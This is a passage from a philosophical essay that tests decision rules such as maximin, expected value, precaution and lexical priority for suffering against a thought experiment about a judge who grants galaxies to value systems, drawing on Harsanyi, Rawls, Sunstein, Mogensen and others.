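An easier reply for the judge would be that B's chance of disaster is below 1 in 10,000, but she would need evidence. Lowering the estimate because she dislikes the result would be wishful thinking. She might instead deny that anyone can know such a number. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) repeats the philosopher Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who could probably be talked into naming the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though nobody would act on the answer. B might hold its galaxy for millions of years, far longer than Elster's forecast covers. But without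 probabilities, the judge also loses her main reason for thinking that the retributive regime A is more dangerous than B.

Decision rules rank actions, whereas the remaining claim is that they can grade value systems. Giving B a galaxy is an action, but B itself is not. The judge could therefore stop grading value systems and compare her own options, such as refusing B, admitting it on conditions or waiting. She could then no longer say that a value system as such deserves no share, only that a particular person in a particular position should refuse it one. Another judge with different options might rightly admit it.

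Someone who uses maximin has fewer ways to avoid the conclusion, because the rule gives the same result for any nonzero probability of disaster and any weight given to suffering. They have to drop the rule, treat disaster as strictly impossible, compare acts instead of value systems, or argue that even an unused galaxy carries some risk of disaster.

### Harsanyi's aeroplane

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, describes someone in New York who is offered a dull, badly paid job there and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job she would have to fly, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, she must take the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much she wants to go to Chicago. Harsanyi adds that anyone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

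He argues that maximin goes wrong because it lets an event settle the whole decision no matter how improbable that event is. Maximin excludes the compassionate view C for the same reason.

The example also has the same weak point as the exclusion argument. Harsanyi assumes that the woman has no chance of dying soon if she stays in New York. Without this assumption, both jobs could end in an early death, and maximin would give little reason to reject the Chicago job. Similarly, maximin forbids crossing the street only if staying on the pavement is perfectly safe, and a car can hit someone there too.

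A more important difference is that the traveller risks her own life for her own benefit. Most of the people who might suffer under B would have had no say in admitting it. That justifies more caution, but hardly unlimited caution, since everyone who drives to work puts strangers at some risk.

Rawls, whose theory of justice was Harsanyi's target, had warned against relying too much on counterexamples, because all theories are presumably mistaken in places. Harsanyi replies that this defends a theory's minor details well, but not its most basic principle. He accepts that maximin often gives sensible advice, but only where maximising expected utility would give roughly the same advice. To find out which rule is better, we have to look at cases where they disagree. The judge can't defend maximin by pointing out that it excludes A, because expected value also excludes A unless wk is below 4.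 We have to compare how the two rules treat B and C instead.

### Rawls's conditions

Rawls proposed maximin for special situations, not everyday choices. As Sunstein explains, he thought it suited cases where the chooser can't assign reliable probabilities, cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options.

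The judge's situation clearly has unacceptable outcomes and arguably lacks reliable probabilities. Whether she cares little about gains depends on her values. Most people would think an empty universe a terrible loss, but a judge who sees no need for happiness when nobody exists to miss it would lose almost nothing by choosing one. On Rawls's own terms, then, maximin might be reasonable for that judge and unreasonable for nearly everyone she excludes.

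Sunstein doesn't think anyone has refuted maximin for choices where the probabilities really are unknown. Economists objected that it assumes infinite aversion to risk, but he answers that this objection relies on probabilities the chooser doesn't have. He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much we would lose by avoiding it. If one option could bring 10 or −5 and another 15 or −6, the choice depends on whether the gap between −5 and −6 is trivial or a matter of life and death. When whole galaxies are at stake, both amounts are enormous, because avoiding the worst case would prevent a galaxy of torment but might also mean losing a galaxy of happy lives.

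### A rule that forbids everything

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects to worst-case thinking for a different reason. The strong form of the precautionary principle requires regulators to control anything that might harm health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sunstein argues that this principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulating can be dangerous too.

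For example, a ban on nuclear power might lead a country to burn more coal. Long tests of new medicines protect patients from side effects but keep useful drugs from people who need them. A strict limit on arsenic in drinking water might make water companies close, and their customers might then dig private wells that contain more arsenic. The expense of a regulation may also lead to deaths. One disputed estimate is that society loses a life for every $7.25 million a regulation costs, or about 28 lives for a $200 million rule. The strong principle therefore forbids both adopting these regulations and going without them.

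Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people consider some of the risks and forget the others. They do this partly because they believe that nature is benign and that danger comes from interfering with it. The judge may be making a similar mistake about empty galaxies. Nobody suffers in them today, but whoever settles them later could cause suffering there.

If an unused galaxy isn't safe, neither strong precaution nor maximin gives any guidance. Strong precaution forbids every option, while maximin ranks them all equally and so permits any of them, including giving everything to A.

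A rule that gives no guidance has a different fault from one that is too strict. If an empty galaxy really is safe, maximin clearly requires leaving it empty, and a person who sincerely believes that no benefit could justify the risk can follow it. She may think other people call the result absurd only because they want the galaxy. But nobody can follow a rule that forbids every option, and a rule that permits every option doesn't help anyone choose, so in either case even she would need another rule to decide.

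Lexical priority doesn't have this second fault, because it still compares probabilities when no option is safe. Critics therefore have to show that its answers are wrong.

Sunstein does not object to weaker forms of precaution, such as refusing to wait for certainty before acting on a serious threat. His examples are also better documented than the judge's. We know a good deal about coal, medicines and wells, but almost nothing about who might settle an empty galaxy. His argument therefore gives the judge a reason to doubt that leaving the galaxy empty is safe, but no estimate of the danger.

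### The drive to the supermarket

Ordinary moral rules can produce equally strange results when someone counts all of an action's remote effects. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, consider a drive to the supermarket. The driver slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, so a different person may be born. That person will affect others in turn, and over the centuries the drive will lead to some deaths in car accidents and prevent others.

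MacAskill and Mogensen compare everyday actions to rolling a pair of enchanted dice. A low roll saves a stranger's life, a high roll kills a stranger, and whoever rolls gets a dollar. Most non-consequentialists think the reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons to help them, so they should refuse to roll. They also have no more reason to expect a trip to the supermarket to save lives than to cause deaths, so by their own principles they should stay at home and do as little as possible.

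The arithmetic resembles the judge's. If killing someone counts twice as heavily as saving someone, a roll with even chances is worth

0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5.

With even chances, any weight on suffering above 1 forbids the roll. The judge needs a weight above 999 to exclude B, because B is much more likely to succeed than to cause a disaster. So a very ordinary moral view could lead to paralysis, but expected value leads to overexclusion only if the judge gives suffering an extraordinary weight or thinks the value systems are much more dangerous.

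The paralysis argument also depends on a distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Someone who stays at home merely allows future car accidents. The judge's rules depend only on outcomes, so they don't make this distinction. If she adopted it, she might find it easier to admit B, because B would be the one doing any harm and she would at most have allowed it.

Both arguments depend on an option that seems harmless. MacAskill and Mogensen aren't certain that sitting still is harmless. After an earthquake, for example, you might be lying on someone who will suffocate unless you move. They reply that if their argument doesn't require people to sit still, it probably requires something nearly as bad, such as never planning anything.

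"The Paralysis Argument", by William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen, suggests that the most promising way out is to act for the sake of the distant future, rather than simply abandon the rules against harm. The expected long-term good then counts in favour of the action. This is extremely demanding, since nearly everything a person did would have to serve that aim. Anyone unwilling to accept this would have to revise the usual views about harming and helping.

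Unless she follows maximin, the judge could avoid excluding B in a similar way, by helping to make it safer. At a wk of 10,000, reducing B's chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20,000 would be enough for her to admit it.

### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

The judge could accept the conclusion instead of rejecting a premise. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) shows how plausible assumptions lead to something close to that conclusion, although he doesn't endorse the result.

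- Some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, would be worse than any number of lives that are almost but not quite worth living.
- However many happy lives we add to a population, the addition makes things worse if enough lives that aren't worth living come with them.

He also makes three assumptions about comparing populations. The first is that for any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good. The second is that if one population is at least as good as another, and that one is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third. The third is that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to which result is better.

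Suppose, for contradiction, that one tortured life were no worse than a million lives that fall just short of being worth living. Two tortured lives would then be no worse than two million slightly bad ones, and ten billion would be no worse than ten quadrillion, which contradicts the first premise. The same reasoning works for any number in place of a million, so a single tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives.

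By the second premise, adding a trillion blissful lives would be a change for the worse if enough slightly bad lives were added with them, say a hundred trillion. One tortured life is worse than those hundred trillion slightly bad lives, so adding it with the trillion blissful lives would also be a change for the worse. The same reasoning applies to any number of blissful lives, however good, so no number of them can make up for one tortured life.

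To avoid this conclusion, we have to give up one of the assumptions. Mogensen can't take seriously giving up transitivity, the principle about three populations. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that if unaffected people did matter, research into ancient Egypt could bear on whether to have children today.

Mogensen finds it plausible that some populations aren't comparable, but accepting this doesn't help much, because the remaining assumptions still imply that some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, can't be outweighed. He cites an estimate that the expected number of future people is 10^28. To keep the expected number of tortured lives below ten billion, each person's chance of such a life would have to be less than one in a billion billion.

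Rejecting the first premise probably means accepting that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of agony. Rejecting the second would mean accepting that some lives are so good that they justify any number of slightly bad ones. That implication may be the easiest to accept, since philosophers have discussed it less and many people have no firm view. It would also matter for B, whose members might fill planets with animals, because the best human lives could justify all those animals' lives if they were only just not worth living.

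Mogensen's conclusion compares outcomes and doesn't cover how to treat risk. But because it concerns a single tortured life, a judge who accepted it could, like Crisp's pessimist, exclude nearly every value system that favored creating people, and wouldn't need to consider remote possibilities to do so.

He thinks the biggest problem with this view is that it seems to support extinction. One reply is to count only lives so bad that perhaps nobody will ever have one as tortured. Another is that we may have strong reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on which population is better.

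### Taking the sufferer's word

Vinding makes a more direct argument in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*. We usually assume that a pleasure is worth some pain if the person who has both thinks so. But some people in agony think that nothing could ever make up for it. Someone else could in theory feel a pleasure so great that they thought it outweighed any agony, though Vinding doubts that such pleasures exist. He argues that if two people did disagree this way, we should side with the one who is suffering.

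His most striking example is Dax Cowart, who was severely burned in a gas explosion in 1973. Cowart begged to die, but doctors treated him against his will for ten months. He later became a lawyer, married and considered himself happy, but still wished they had let him die.

Cowart's case is strong evidence that a good life afterwards doesn't always change a person's mind. It doesn't show that everyone in extreme pain would agree with him, or that one person's verdict should govern what happens to others. Vinding's principle also gives priority to verdicts that last only a moment. A woman in labour might think for one minute that nothing could be worth the pain, and an hour later be glad she had gone through it. On his view, that minute would count as suffering that nothing can outweigh.

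Vinding also imagines two children who must either both ride a roller coaster or both stay off it. One would love the ride and the other would find it very unpleasant, but both would be fine without it. Most people would keep them off, and he thinks many would do so no matter how many other children wanted to ride.

That reaction might have more to do with forcing a child onto the ride than with how bad the experience is. Mogensen makes a similar point about Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. Some citizens leave when they find out, but the child goes on suffering. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with those who leave because the city is wronging the child and the leavers don't want to be complicit. He would feel differently if the child lived in a distant country and the city's happiness didn't depend on the child's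 misery. He would then no longer feel that the suffering had to end if rescuing the child would destroy the city's happiness.

If Mogensen is right, a judge could refuse A because it would torture people for its own purposes, and still admit C. She could refuse to take part in cruelty without having to accept that nothing can outweigh suffering.

### Too much power for anyone

The conclusion may also sound more absurd than it is because it seems to condemn people's values. Most of us would refuse to let any private citizen own a nuclear weapon, ourselves included, because one mistake or fit of anger could do too much damage. We can refuse without thinking that all our neighbours are murderers, and someone who makes no exception for herself is being consistent. A galaxy would give its owners far more power than a bomb, so perhaps we should expect a careful person to trust nobody with one.

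This is a good argument against letting anyone rule a galaxy without supervision. It is a weaker argument for excluding anyone altogether, because people's power can be limited without excluding them. For example, private citizens aren't allowed to own nuclear weapons, but they can still own houses and vote.

Writers who give priority to suffering often deny that their views have drastic practical consequences. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* answers the charge that such views support destroying the world by arguing that people can combine a special concern for suffering with other values that forbid attempting this. It adds that even those who care only about suffering have reason to protect knowledge and autonomy, which can help prevent it. It also argues that classical utilitarianism has worse implications in theory,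 since it could justify vast amounts of extreme suffering if that made enough happy people even happier.

Tomasik's proposal to bargain with people who want to settle space is a practical example of this cooperative approach. These replies work well for someone who weighs probabilities, but they are less convincing if preventing suffering has lexical priority. Any value ranked below it could only break ties, so a rule against mass exclusion would have to rank at least as high to do more than that.

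### Tiny chances of vast good

Extreme stakes remain a problem even without worst-case rules. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) examines fanaticism, the view that for any bad outcome, a tiny chance of something sufficiently terrible would be worse, and for any good outcome, a tiny chance of something sufficiently wonderful would be better.

*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) describes a choice between saving one life for certain and paying for speculative research that has a tiny chance of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. Expected value theory recommends the research.

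The same reasoning could help a terrible candidate. Suppose that a fourth value system, D, is almost certain to fill its share with torment, but has one chance in a trillion of creating something a quadrillion times as good as an ordinary flourishing galaxy. With wk at 100, each unit of share is worth about

0.000000000001 × 1,000,000,000,000,000 − 100 = 900.

C is worth slightly less than 1. The judge should therefore give everything to D, even though D will almost certainly torture people. Raising wk above 1,000 would exclude D, but another candidate could offer a tiny chance of something even better.

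She could prevent this by limiting how much any good outcome counts. If no good outcome counted for more than ten flourishing galaxies, D's tiny chance would be worth almost nothing. Limiting how much bad outcomes count would also make her less likely to exclude harmless systems. For example, if no disaster could outweigh more than 10,000 flourishing galaxies, B would still fail but C would pass.

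Limits also have a drawback. Beckstead and Thomas describe a choice between recklessness, timidity and non-transitivity. A reckless person will risk almost anything for even a tiny chance of a large enough prize. A timid person sometimes refuses a slightly less likely prize, however much larger it is. Someone who avoids both has to rank options non-transitively.

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) argues that reasonable people can differ in how much weight they give to extreme risks, although the strictest versions of fanaticism and its opposite are irrational. If so, the judge may be entitled to worry a lot about small chances of disaster, but she can't call B's members irrational merely because they worry less. That makes it harder to justify excluding them on that basis.

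People who look only at the worst outcomes have the opposite problem, because no chance of a good outcome can sway them. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) notes that regulators who follow maximin may give up "miracles", his word for extraordinary benefits with a low or unknown probability. He thinks maximin is usually a terrible rule for regulators, but it can make sense if the probabilities are unknown, or if disasters are bad enough to justify prevention on ordinary cost-benefit grounds.

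### What the judge would have to give up

What the argument refutes therefore depends on both the rule and the weight. Suppose an unused share is perfectly safe and the judge is certain that C should have a share. The table shows what she would then have to give up, assuming her alternative to maximin is expected value.

| Rule | wk = 100 | wk = 1,000,000 | Nothing can outweigh astronomical suffering |
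|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | The rule | The rule, and either the weight or C's estimated risk | The rule and the weight |
| Expected value | Nothing | The weight or C's estimated risk | The weight |
| Expected value, ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The argument refutes maximin most clearly when wk is 100. Expected value would then exclude only A, so B and C fail only because of maximin. When wk is 1,000,000, C fails even under expected value. To admit C, the judge has to find evidence that it is more than ten times as safe as she thought, or accept that fewer than a million flourishing galaxies could make up for one galaxy of torment.

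In the last column, whether the argument refutes the absolute weight depends on which belief she holds more firmly. If she is surer that C deserves a share than that nothing can outweigh such suffering, it does. If Mogensen's premises or Cowart's testimony has convinced her that nothing can, she can accept that C gets no share, and the argument does not refute the weight. In the bottom row she can keep both beliefs, but only by ignoring C's chance of disaster altogether.

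If an unused share isn't safe, maximin fails at every weight, because it gives her no way to choose. Expected value and lexical priority still give her one, and they may now favour C even if she thinks nothing could outweigh the suffering C might cause.
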